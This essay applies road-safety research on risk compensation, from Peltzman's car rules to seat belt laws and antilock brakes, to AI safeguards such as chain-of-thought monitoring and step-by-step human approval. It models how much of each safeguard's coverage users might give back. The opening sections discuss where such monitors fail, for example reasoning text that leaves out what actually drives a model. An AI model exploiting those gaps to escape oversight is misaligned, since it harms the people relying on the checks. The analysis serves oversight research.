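# Will users adapt away safety properties that depend on task difficulty?

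## Safeguards that work better or worse as tasks get harder

Some safeguards around AI systems work well on hard tasks and poorly on easy ones, and others do the reverse. How much they protect depends on what people ask the system to do, which changes all the time. A company might start by asking an AI model for small corrections to its software, and six months later ask it for whole programs. The safeguards would then catch either more or less than they used to, even though nobody had changed them.

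The safeguards may be one reason people change their behavior. Road safety researchers have worried about this for most of a century, because a driver with better brakes can drive faster and then gets less safety from them than the engineers promised. AI users might respond similarly, by handing over riskier work or checking it less. Testing the AI alone can't show whether they do, because that depends on human behavior.

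Readable reasoning is a safeguard that should work best on hard tasks. Many language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, work through a problem in text, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. A person or a second AI system can monitor this text for signs of trouble. How well this works depends on reasoning transparency, or monitorability, which is the degree to which a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing and why. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, gave a reason to expect more of it on hard tasks. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row internally. Any longer sequence has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. On an easy task, the model may not need the text, and then the text may have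 little to do with the answer. But the text can leave out influences on the model even when the model needs it, as Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*.

Step-by-step human approval tends to become less common as tasks get harder. With this safeguard, a person allows or refuses each of an AI agent's actions, such as running code or sending a message, before it happens. This is quick when the agent edits one line of code but tedious when it takes hundreds of steps to write a compiler. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported some form of human involvement, a looser standard than approval of every step, in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

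"Hard" means something slightly different for each safeguard. For readable reasoning, it means relative difficulty, or how hard a task is for a particular model rather than for a person. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured this by how often the model gets such tasks right. On one set of school arithmetic problems, a small model called Gemma answered 86.5% correctly and a similar-sized model called Llama 55.3%, so the problems were fairly easy for Gemma and much harder for Llama. Jia and Mu concede that accuracy is a rough measure, because it mixes the difficulty of the task with the competence of the model. For human approval, difficulty depends roughly on the number of steps and the patience of the person watching. Tasks that are hard in one sense are often hard in the other, but not always. Renaming a term across a thousand files is bad for both safeguards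 because it is easy for a model and very dull to approve, while a short, deep mathematics question is good for both because it is hard for a model and involves few steps.

### Risk compensation and the offset ratio

Risk compensation, or offsetting behavior, means that people respond to a safety measure by acting less cautiously, which cancels some or all of its benefit. In a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention researchers, Hedlund described it as the hypothesis that we "use up" the additional safety through riskier actions. This response need not be foolish. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), a review of the road-safety literature, gives the economist's explanation that drivers weigh the benefits of speed against the added chance of dying. A safer car reduces that added chance, so they drive faster, but they may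 still end up safer than before. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study of American car safety rules made the idea famous, did not predict how large the offset would be.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis makes the stronger claim that people adjust until risk returns to its earlier level. On this account, each person has a target level of risk, keeps comparing it with the risk they currently feel, and acts to close the gap, as a thermostat does with temperature. A safety measure that doesn't change the target therefore brings no lasting gain. Wilde's supporters cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply while drivers were wary, but accident rates returned to their old level within about a year. This shows that people respond to danger as they feel it. But we would expect the extra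 care to fade as drivers got used to the new side of the road, whether or not they had a target level of risk.

A worse problem for homeostasis is that no result counts against the theory unless someone can measure the target level of risk separately. The theory predicts that the number of accidents will stay the same after a safety measure, but a fall can be explained as a change in the target. Masliah (2018), in *A Primer on Risk Compensation*, takes this point from the Norwegian traffic researcher Rune Elvik. A remark the statistician R. J. Smeed made in 1949 still seems about right. He said that better roads will nearly always have some tendency to produce faster driving, but that there is no reason why the two should cancel exactly.

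So the useful thing to ask is how much of the gain people give back. The offset ratio is the share of the expected safety gain, computed with behavior held fixed, that is lost to changed behavior:

offset ratio = 1 − (actual gain ÷ expected gain)

Suppose engineers expect a measure to cut accidents by 20%, but accidents fall by only 14%. The missing 6 points are 30% of the expected 20, so the offset ratio is 30%. Under full homeostasis, it would be 100%.

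The ratio is based on a formula from Evans, in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991). Evans wrote the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the change expected on engineering grounds, where f is the feedback from human behavior. The offset ratio is minus f. In a 1976 experiment, Evans and Robert Herman asked drivers to judge the last moment at which they would pull out across the path of an oncoming car. Greater engine power gave the drivers an extra half second of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, so the offset ratio was 74%.

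The ratio can fall outside the range of 0 to 100%. Evans cites a five-year study in which drivers hit about twice as many pedestrians per person crossing in painted crosswalks as in unpainted ones. The paint apparently made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers any more careful, and the offset was above 100%. The ratio is negative when people become more careful and the gain exceeds the forecast.

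Because of this wide range, Evans disliked the term "risk compensation", which suggests that responses go only one way and names the effect after a presumed explanation. The complaint is fair, and it matters in practice because the expected gain is also an estimate. If the measure in the example could only ever have cut accidents by 16%, a fall of 14% means an offset of 12.5%, and most of the apparent compensation came from engineers overestimating the gain. A smaller gain than expected does not by itself show that anyone changed their behavior.

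### Workload and coverage

With cars, the change in behavior is mostly a change in how people drive. AI users can also change what they hand over. Their workload is the mix of tasks that they give a system, described here by the share of tasks at each level of difficulty. Coverage is the share of that workload on which a safeguard works. If w(d) is the share of tasks at difficulty d, and s(d) is the safeguard's success rate on those tasks, then

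coverage = Σ w(d) × s(d)

where the sum runs over all the levels of difficulty. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which users move a fifth of their work from easy tasks to hard ones.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workload, before | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of workload, after | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Readable reasoning works on | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Human approval works on | 90% | 75% | 65% |

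Before the move, readable reasoning covers 46% of the work (0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 90%). With the new shares, it covers 60%. Human approval falls from 80.5% to 75.5%, although both safeguards work as well as before at each level of difficulty.

When the success rates at each difficulty level stay fixed, only the tasks that moved between levels change a safeguard's overall success rate. A fifth of the work moved from easy to hard. For readable reasoning, the success rate is 70 points higher on hard tasks than on easy ones, so the overall rate rose by a fifth of that, or 14 points. For human approval, the rate is 25 points lower on hard tasks, so the overall rate fell by 5 points. When work shifts toward harder tasks, the overall rate rises for safeguards that work better on them, falls for those that work worse, and stays the same for those that work equally well at every difficulty.

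This five-point change raises the share of work that escapes approval from 19.5% to 24.5%, an increase of about a quarter.

A developer who relies on both safeguards would notice very little change. If the two fail independently, at least one of them works on 92.3% of tasks before the move and 93.2% after it. That assumption is optimistic, because a long and confusing task could defeat both the reader of the reasoning and the person approving the steps for the same reason. Still, keeping both makes sense because one works better as tasks get harder while the other works worse, so they offset each other to some degree.

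Coverage treats every task as equally dangerous, which is surely wrong. Korbak and colleagues think it likely that many of the most severe risks from AI require difficult reasoning, although they call the question open. If they are right, covering hard tasks matters more than covering easy ones. Coverage is also a share of all tasks, so it can rise even as the number of uncovered tasks grows. If the total grows from 1,000 tasks to 2,000 while the coverage of readable reasoning rises from 46% to 60%, uncovered tasks increase from 540 to 800.

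Anthropic offers two explanations for the lower human involvement on complex tasks. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom anyway. To the extent that the second explanation holds, involvement falls because different users take on the complex tasks, and a cautious beginner who moves on to harder work might still approve nearly everything.

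### Compensation or drift

The users in the example may have moved to harder tasks because of the safeguard. Knowing that they can stop the agent at any step, they may trust it with jobs they would otherwise have done themselves. This is called risk compensation. They may instead have moved for reasons unrelated to the safeguard, which is workload drift. The same shift in tasks changes coverage by the same amount in either case. But if someone removed the safeguard, risk compensation would stop, perhaps after a delay while users changed their habits, while workload drift would continue.

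Compensation by users would be only one of many causes of change in data like these. The number of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and new users bring new work. Anthropic suspects that users also returned from the winter holidays with office tasks in place of hobby projects. Users may be growing more ambitious, and the product keeps improving. Anthropic says it cannot measure these influences separately.

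Suppose that the safeguard in the invented example is human approval, and that users' response to it caused only a quarter of the shift, while a more capable model caused the rest. Without that response, the workload would have moved to 35% easy, 30% medium and 35% hard, and approval would have covered 76.75% of it instead of the actual 75.5%. If the safety gain is proportional to coverage, users offset 1.25 of those 76.75 points, which is an offset ratio of about 1.6%. Attributing all 5 lost points to compensation, as in a naive before-and-after comparison, gives a ratio of 6.2%, nearly four times too high.

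If the whole shift were a response to the monitoring of readable reasoning, it would have raised coverage from 46% to 60%. The offset ratio, again measured by coverage alone, would be about −30%, and it is negative because the shift would have added to the safeguard's coverage instead of reducing it. Whether users would be safer overall depends on how much more harm a hard task can do, which coverage does not measure.

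Users can also respond without changing their workload. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor list three ways people might cancel out a change in the riskiness of their surroundings. They can behave differently within the same activity, switch to another activity, or avoid the physical risk altogether. They add that this scheme has little empirical support so far. The distinction between the first two responses applies well to AI. A user who trusts the agent's other protections may give it the same tasks as before but skim the approval requests, which lowers s(d) without changing w(d). If skimming reduced approval on hard tasks from 65% to 55%, coverage after the move would be 71.5%, with 5 of the 9 lost points due to the changed workload and 4 to the skimming.

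Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that applies the economics to AI developers, would give these two responses different names. It uses "crowding out" for cases where one party's safety work leads another to do less of its own, and "risk compensation" for more dangerous use. Road researchers usually count both as compensation, since a driver who pays less attention and a driver who speeds up both give up some of their safety. For AI, it helps to separate the two at least in the data, because a record of the tasks users submit would show a changed workload but not skimming.

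### Hedlund's four conditions

People are unlikely to compensate for a safety measure unless four conditions hold. Hedlund proposed these conditions, and Vrolix sets them out with a rule of thumb for each.

- People notice the measure. Better brakes and studded tires make themselves felt every time the driver uses them. Few drivers know about the steel beams inside their car doors, and Evans puts the response to those very close to zero.
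- The measure affects them. It may change the physical task, as brakes do, or it may change their attitude or how safe they feel.
- They have a motive to change. Some drivers want to arrive sooner, and others are content with the speed they already drive.
- They are able to change. Drivers have a lot of freedom, because the police do not enforce most traffic laws rigorously. Under tight control, even a person with every reason to take more risk cannot do so.

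Hedlund calls this set of conditions the "compensation index", a name that makes it sound more exact than it is. The conditions help predict where compensation will be absent, but not how large it will be where it occurs.

The condition about noticing may also be too simple. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, had adults wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The researchers presented the helmet only as a mount, and nothing in the laboratory posed a danger that a helmet could reduce. Those wearing helmets still scored higher on measures of risk taking. If the effect is real, a safety measure can influence people who are not thinking about safety. However, these laboratory scores are weak evidence of a change in how people ride or work.

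Elvik adds to Hedlund's list a factor that seems especially relevant to AI. People are more likely to adapt to a measure if they had already adapted to the risk that it reduces. For example, drivers slow down on a narrow road, so they speed up once it is wider. Many AI users presumably hold back some work because they do not trust the system with it. If a safeguard removes that distrust, they could hand over all of that work at once.

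Step-by-step approval meets all of Hedlund's conditions fairly easily. Users see every request, each request interrupts their work, they want to finish sooner, and they can click "yes" without reading or give the agent a bigger job. By contrast, when a chain-of-thought monitor runs on the developer's own computers and seldom blocks anything, most users won't know it is there. If Hedlund is right, users will hardly compensate for it, and changes in its coverage will mostly be drift.

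The developer does know about the monitor, however, and can compensate too. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Because this method makes models more reliable, it may make some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would. A company that trusts its monitor could likewise compensate by letting its models take on harder work with fewer other checks, even if its customers had never heard of the monitor.

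## United States car safety rules and seat belt laws

The debate over how much drivers offset safety gains by driving less carefully began with federal rules for new American cars in the mid to late 1960s. Econlib, an economics website, lists the required equipment as seat belts for every occupant, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windshield, a padded instrument panel and a dual braking system. Apart from the brakes, this equipment protects only the people inside the car, and only during a crash.

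Peltzman used this difference to look for risk compensation. Drivers who feel safer and take less care will have more crashes. Occupants may still be safer overall, because each crash is less likely to kill them, but pedestrians face the extra crashes without extra protection. So if drivers compensate, deaths should shift from people inside cars to people outside them. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, traces the basic idea to a 1970 paper by Lester Lave and W. E. Weber, but Peltzman developed it more fully, and his numbers made it controversial.

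### Peltzman's projection

His 1975 study used engineers' studies to estimate how many lives the required equipment should save. These implied that annual highway deaths would be 20% higher without the equipment, so if 120 people would have died without it, about 100 should die with it.

He then asked his research assistant to estimate statistically how many people would have died without the government's rules. The assistant looked at how published death rates had varied with economic and other conditions before the rules, and used that relationship to project the death rate forward. Subtracting actual deaths from projected deaths should have shown the benefit of the rules, but the assistant couldn't find any benefit.

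Peltzman concluded that the offset was virtually complete (an offset ratio of about 100%). The pattern of deaths fitted his theory, with some occupants' lives saved but more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. His most confidently stated result was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). The abstract of *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, which he wrote for the American Enterprise Institute in December 1975, describes the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers. That is a much weaker claim, because some increase in risk-taking is compatible with any offset ratio above zero, while an unchanged death rate requires the full 100%.

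The stronger claim depends heavily on the projection. According to Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, the American rate of automobile deaths fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010. An analyst must therefore estimate how much of the fall after the rules would have happened anyway, and a modest error can change the conclusion. Suppose that 120 people would have died without the rules, engineers expect 100 deaths with them, and 105 people actually die. The rules were expected to save 20 lives but saved 15, so the offset ratio is 25%. If the analyst instead projects only 105 deaths without the rules, they appear to have saved nobody, and the offset ratio is 100%. That projection is one-eighth too low, an error that could come from misjudging the yearly trend by two percentage points for seven years.

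### Disputes over the national figures

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, criticized Peltzman's assumptions, model and data. He pointed out that several researchers had found that occupants in crashes were substantially less likely to die if they had belts or rode in cars built to the federal standards. Those findings are compatible with Peltzman's claim that there were more crashes.

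Evidence on people outside the car bears more directly on Peltzman's claim. *Risk Compensation* (Pless, 2016) cites an analysis in which cars that met the regulations had 40% fewer occupant deaths and were also much less likely to strike other people, which is the opposite of what his theory predicts. This evidence isn't conclusive, because owners of newer cars may drive differently from owners of older ones, and the rules also improved the brakes.

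Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, found that Peltzman's result was quite sensitive to reasonable changes in his statistical model. Their own analysis of death rates suggested that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

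In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) also used time-series data and reached an intermediate result. They found some offsetting behavior, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it, which puts the offset ratio above zero and well below 100%. They added that the key question for policy makers is how much offsetting actually occurs.

So researchers working with much the same history estimated a complete offset, a partial one and almost none. National figures supply only one observation a year, and incomes, roads, cars and drinking habits were changing at the same time. Researchers also couldn't observe the United States without the rules over the same period. Even *Buckle up or slow down?*, which set out a broader model of how drivers respond, describes its estimates as imprecise.

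Peltzman later became critical of his own statistics. In a 2016 interview with Chicago Booth Review, he called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. But he stood by the question, and said that his critics accept the basic theory of an offsetting response and that the continuing debate is about its magnitude in specific cases. That is a fair description of Crandall and Graham, but not of Pless, who regards risk compensation itself as unproven.

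### Wilde's target level of risk

Peltzman's estimate of 100% was for one country and one set of rules. Wilde (1982) generalized it in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, arguing that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the target level of risk in the population.

In Wilde's account, people aim for a target level of risk, the one at which they expect the greatest net benefit. They do not try to minimize risk, because that would mean never going anywhere. The chances of injury from everything people do in a year add up to that year's accident rate, which influences how much risk they perceive and therefore what they do next. To lower the target, Wilde favored rewarding safe behavior, reasoning that people with more to look forward to will want to stay alive.

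If the target in Wilde's account is the level of risk with the greatest net benefit, a device that makes speed less dangerous could well change the target, because it changes the benefits and drawbacks of taking risks. In the economists' explanation, drivers keep part of the improvement as safety, so Wilde needs to explain why people would keep none.

In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans used death rates to argue against Wilde's theory that drivers hold their risk per hour constant. Deaths per mile of travel were more than 800% higher on some rural American roads than on urban Interstates, and more than 900% higher in the whole country in 1921 than in 1988. People cover more miles per hour on a good road, but not the nine times as many needed to explain the first gap. Risk also rises sharply within a single trip whenever a driver reaches an intersection. Evans compared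 the driver to a pilot, who cannot make landing as safe as cruising at 35,000 feet.

According to Wilde, North Americans died in motor vehicles at about the same rate per head in 1996 as in 1923. Deaths per head can stay level while deaths per mile fall sharply if people drive far more. A defender of Wilde could call this extra travel compensation for safer roads. But many people also bought cars and moved to suburbs for reasons that had little to do with safety, so most of the extra travel may not be a response to safer roads.

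Pless, an emeritus professor of pediatrics and epidemiology at McGill University, used cases from outside the road. Wilde had claimed that childproof medicine bottles failed to reduce poisonings because parents became careless about storing them. Pless replied that poisoning deaths among young Canadians fell by 47% in the 35 years after 1962, the period in which the packaging became widespread. Better treatment might explain some of that fall. The broader point is harder to answer: if deaths from injury fell for decades because everyone's target fell, Wilde's supporters owe an account of what lowered it. (Pless later corrected inaccurate quotations in his article, but these came from Gamble and Walker's helmet study and do not affect the argument.)

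Wilde (1986) argued in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data* that seven cases Evans had brought against the theory did not justify rejecting it. He considered the first case consistent with the theory and the second mistaken.

The matter is hard to settle partly because preventing a death in one place may lead to a death in another. In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, Wilde, Robertson and Pless debated whether accidents simply move when engineers improve one stretch of road. Adams, in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, calls the theory plausible but untestable, partly because the target level of risk can't be measured and no index covers every kind of accident loss. Hoyes and colleagues provided some laboratory support, reporting that people in a driving simulator overcompensated on specific behaviors. But a simulator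 is a questionable place to measure how people trade safety against speed, because nobody can get hurt in one.

### Why belt wearers are hard to compare

The state seat belt laws, unlike the national rules, gave researchers a comparison group, because states adopted them at different times. New York's law took effect in December 1984, and by the end of 1997 every other state except New Hampshire had one.

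In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav combined the dates of these laws with state records of belt use, most of which came from observers who watched cars at intersections. The records mattered because Peltzman's theory is about people who wear belts, so a law that everyone ignores should not make anyone drive worse.

Simply comparing belt use with deaths is misleading for two reasons. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which makes belts look harmful. Cautious people, who have fewer crashes anyway, are also more likely to buckle up, which makes belts look more effective than they are. Cohen and Einav were mainly worried about the first problem. Their estimates show how much the method matters. The table gives the change in deaths per mile associated with a 1% increase in belt use, such as from 50% to 50.5% of occupants.

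| Comparison | Car occupants | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Between states | +0.11% | +0.16% |
| Within each state over time | −0.05% | −0.12% |
| Only changes in belt use that follow from the laws | −0.13% | −0.04% |

Read alone, the top row would imply that wearing belts causes more deaths both inside and outside cars. Garbacz, who had found little offset in 1985, later obtained similar positive estimates and accepted the theory of compensation. Cohen and Einav reproduced that result and argued that it probably arose because dangerous conditions lead people to wear belts.

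The middle row compares each state with itself, which removes lasting differences between states, such as bad weather or winding roads, but not changes within a state. If deaths rise one year and the government responds with a seat belt campaign, belt use and deaths will still rise together.

For the bottom row, Cohen and Einav used the laws as what economists call an instrument, something that changes belt use without otherwise affecting deaths. Laws with secondary enforcement, which let police fine people for not wearing a belt only after stopping them for another offense, raised belt use by about 11 percentage points. Laws with primary enforcement, which let police stop a car for a missing belt alone, raised it by about 22. Cohen and Einav then estimated how deaths changed with these increases alone. A state has mostly the same drivers just before and just after a law, so a change in its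 total deaths cannot come from cautious drivers being more likely to wear belts.

This approach works only if states did not pass the laws in response to rising deaths. Cohen and Einav argued that politics decided the timing, because legislatures had crowded agendas and opponents raised concerns about individual rights and police discrimination. Statistical tests showed no sign that earlier trends in deaths predicted when a state would pass its law.

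On this evidence, belts saved occupants' lives, and the change in deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists was not statistically significant. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from a 0.28% fall to a 0.20% rise in deaths for each 1% increase in belt use. About 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people died on the roads each year. At the upper end of that margin, a 1% increase in belt use would have saved about 47 occupants and killed about 10 people outside cars, offsetting roughly a fifth of the gain.

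One result still looks like compensation. When Cohen and Einav compared deaths directly with the laws, leaving out belt use, primary enforcement was associated with about 8% more deaths among people outside cars. The increase disappeared in another version of the same model, and they left the result unexplained.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and added 22 years of data, during which 21 states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. They also used a newer estimator, which guards against errors when a law's effect varies between states or grows with time. Primary laws reduced deaths among occupants by 5 to 9%. The effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the model. The puzzling rise in deaths outside cars was no longer statistically significant in the longer record, and neither were most of the other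 estimates for people outside cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, an upgrade from secondary to primary enforcement was associated with a statistically significant increase in deaths outside cars in three of four versions.

### The offset ratio for belt laws

The belt laws saved fewer lives than the government's method implied. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expected 5,536 fewer deaths a year if national belt use rose from 68% to 90%, while Cohen and Einav estimated about 1,500 to 3,000. If NHTSA's number is used as the expected gain, the offset ratio would be between 46% and 73%. Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to NHTSA's number, which is based on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes. That rate differs from the belt use that observers count on the road.

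A rough calculation shows how much the estimated offset depends on who obeys the law. Before the laws, about 31% of people in front seats wore belts, and primary enforcement raised that by about 22 percentage points. Laboratory studies suggest that a belt prevents 40 to 50% of deaths in crashes, so I use the midpoint, 45%. If everyone crashes equally often, deaths among occupants should fall by about 11.5%. They actually fell by 5 to 9%, which implies an offset ratio of 22 to 57%.

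But people who go without a belt even when the law requires one are probably less careful than everyone else. If they crash twice as often, which is a guess, they account for most of the deaths. The law doesn't protect them, so the expected fall shrinks to about 7.4% without anyone changing how they drive. The same actual fall then gives an offset ratio of between −22% and 32%, and most of the apparent compensation disappears.

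Studies that use crash tests or police reports find that seat belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of whole states find a reduction of roughly 10%. Maheshri and Winston think the larger figures are inflated, because studies of crashes miss any extra crashes that belted drivers cause and the crashes that careful drivers avoid. The same objection applies to official counts of lives saved, insofar as they rely on how well equipment works in a crash. NHTSA estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 through 2012, but that total would be too high if the technologies led drivers to crash more.

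But the gap between 40 to 60% and 10% does not measure compensation, because it also reflects who buckles up. The larger figures describe the benefit to a person who wears a belt, while the smaller ones describe how a population's deaths change as more people wear them. Maheshri and Winston also note that belt use rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023 while deaths fell by only about 2%. They find it hard to name anything else that could have kept deaths from falling further, though smartphones seem an obvious candidate.

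The state totals fit both readings because they combine the number of crashes with the chance that a crash kills someone. A small fall in deaths could mean that belts protect people well but drivers have become careless, or that the law mostly reached people who seldom crash. Deaths outside cars were meant to distinguish these explanations, but 5,000 a year is only about 100 per state, and a typical state's figure would vary by around 10% by chance alone. Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, reported that most earlier tests had found some offsetting, and warned that using totals can mix up a policy's effect with the kind of people it affects most. Twenty years later, two of the three consider state totals the most credible source, provided there is a comparison like the one the staggered belt laws allow. Peltzman's national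 series had no such comparison, so the offset ratio for the 1960s rules is even less certain.

Observing how people drive avoids some of this trouble. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* cites field studies in which drivers forced by law to wear belts drove no differently from how non-wearers were estimated to drive. On a test track, drivers did not systematically change their speed when they put a belt on or took it off. Evans put the offset ratio for belt laws between −20% and 10%. He thought that drivers respond much more to the chance of a crash than to how badly it would hurt them, just as a likely $20 fine slows traffic more than a remote chance of death does. His range looks narrower than the state data can support. An offset of a quarter or a third remains possible, but a complete offset does not fit a lasting fall of 5 to 9% in occupant deaths with no clear rise in deaths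 among people outside the car.

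## Antilock brakes and airbags

If Evans is right that drivers respond more to the chance of a crash than to how badly it would hurt them, antilock brakes should cause more risk compensation than airbags. The brakes can prevent a crash, while an airbag only makes one less harmful. Drivers can also hear antilock brakes working and feel the pedal vibrate, but an airbag stays out of sight until a crash.

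Drivers in an emergency often brake so hard that the wheels lock. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead and won't steer, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin. Antilock brakes sense that a wheel is about to lock, then release and reapply its brake many times a second, so the driver can brake hard and still steer. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, describe NHTSA's track tests of the system. In 494 straight emergency stops with it switched on, no car turned sideways. Stopping distances were 14% shorter on wet asphalt or concrete but only 5% shorter on dry concrete. They were 28% longer on gravel, which piles up in front of locked wheels and helps stop the car.

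A German forecast used past crashes to estimate the safety benefit of this kind of performance. It predicted that antilock brakes on every car could reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%, according to Evans in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*.

### The Munich taxis

In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested antilock brakes on taxi drivers in Munich. They took their hypothesis from Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which implies that antilock brakes bring no lasting benefit. Drivers got taxis with or without antilock brakes at random, so the two groups should have been about equally careful to begin with. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

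The two groups crashed at about the same rate, so drivers' compensation offset roughly all of the safety benefit, measured by number of crashes. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions.

Evans points out, however, that the two groups had different types of crashes, and that the crashes the brakes apparently caused were less severe than the ones they prevented. If so, the brakes reduced total harm, and the offset ratio for harm was below 100%. The researchers measured behavior about two years after the accident data ended, so they could not link particular habits to particular crashes.

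Taxi drivers may be unusually quick to compensate. They brake in city traffic all day, so they learn what their brakes can do, and arriving sooner lets them pick up the next fare sooner. Private motorists have less practice and usually less to gain, so I expect them to offset less of the safety benefit.

### Drivers who choose their own equipment

Private motorists also choose their cars, which makes the effect of a safety device harder to measure. As with seat belts, cautious people may be more likely to have the device, and their caution can hide any compensation.

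Mannering and colleagues tried to solve this problem with records of individual drivers. They surveyed 1,307 people in Washington State about their cars and matched the answers to police-reported accidents from 1992 to 1996. Airbags were not yet compulsory, and during those years 271 of the drivers switched to a car that had one. A similar number switched to a car with antilock brakes.

The statistical model jointly estimated whether a driver had an airbag, whether they had antilock brakes, whether they had a collision, and whether anyone was visibly injured. Each outcome depended on factors the survey measured, such as education or length of commute, and on unmeasured factors, which could be correlated across outcomes. If unmeasured caution led people both to buy airbags and to avoid crashes, it would appear as a negative correlation between the unmeasured factors behind airbags and those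 behind collisions, and the estimated effect of airbags would not include the safety that came from caution.

Separating the two required an instrument, as the belt laws had been for belt use. Mannering and colleagues used insurance discounts and whether the driver had owned another car with the same device. The ownership history is a questionable instrument because someone whose other car had an airbag may have chosen that car out of caution too.

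In the study, married drivers were more likely to have both devices, and drivers with some college education were more likely to have airbags. Drivers whose age, income or traffic violations suggested less concern for safety were no more likely to buy either. The model gave little sign that unmeasured differences in caution affected who owned the devices, since none of the four correlations between owning a device and having an accident was clearly different from zero. A simpler model that didn't correct for such differences also showed no statistically significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries.

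Mannering and colleagues concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips. But they had no data on speed, and their statistically insignificant result is too weak to support that conclusion. The sample contained only 16 accidents with a visible injury or worse. The model's best estimate was that airbags made such accidents about 20% less likely, but the margin of error ranged from 69% less likely to 29% more likely.

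The offset ratio is therefore almost unknown. Mannering and colleagues compare the 20% with an NHTSA forecast of up to 40%, which gives an offset ratio of 50%. But they also cite NHTSA forecasts of up to 40% fewer deaths and 20% fewer injuries, and the injury forecast gives an offset ratio of zero. Compensation should also have caused more collisions among drivers with airbags, but the estimate was of fewer collisions, though it too was statistically insignificant.

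Other evidence on airbags is no clearer. Mannering and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which injury claims rose after car models gained airbags, but later researchers suspected that the rise came from including rental cars in the data.

### A shift from one kind of crash to another

National crash records contain many more accidents. To study antilock brakes, NHTSA compared cars of the same makes and models with and without them. For each group, it divided the number of crashes that antilock brakes might affect by the number they could hardly affect, such as those in which the car was hit while stopped. This corrects for differences in how much people drive and for some of the differences in who buys the cars.

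In early results covering 1989 to 1993, antilock brakes reduced fatal collisions between vehicles on wet roads by 24%, but cars that had them were in 28% more fatal run-off-road crashes. The gains and losses almost cancelled out, which surprised nearly everyone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, also found a 28% rise in cars running off the road.

Kahane and Dang repeated the analysis with data from 1995 to 2007. They also adjusted for airbags, which many models had gained at about the same time as antilock brakes. Earlier studies had wrongly credited the brakes with some of the lives that airbags saved. The table shows Kahane and Dang's estimates of how antilock brakes affected passenger car crashes.

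| Type of crash | Fatal crashes | All crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All types | −1% | −6% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +1% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | +8% |
| Colliding with another vehicle, at fault | −4% | −17% |

The 1% fall in fatal crashes was not statistically significant, but the 6% fall in all crashes was. On wet, snowy or icy roads, where antilock brakes activate most often, at-fault collisions with other vehicles fell by 37%, but fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 34%.

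This is almost the reverse of the Munich result, where the number of crashes stayed the same and the harm apparently fell. Wilde's supporters could argue that people hold the unchanged total constant in each case, but the target would have to be crashes in Munich and deaths in the United States. A Canadian insurance study that Evans cites looks more like homeostasis. Drivers with antilock brakes made 9% fewer claims, but the average claim was 10% more severe, so the total barely changed (0.91 × 1.10 = 1.00). One such match isn't enough to show that drivers were aiming for a constant total.

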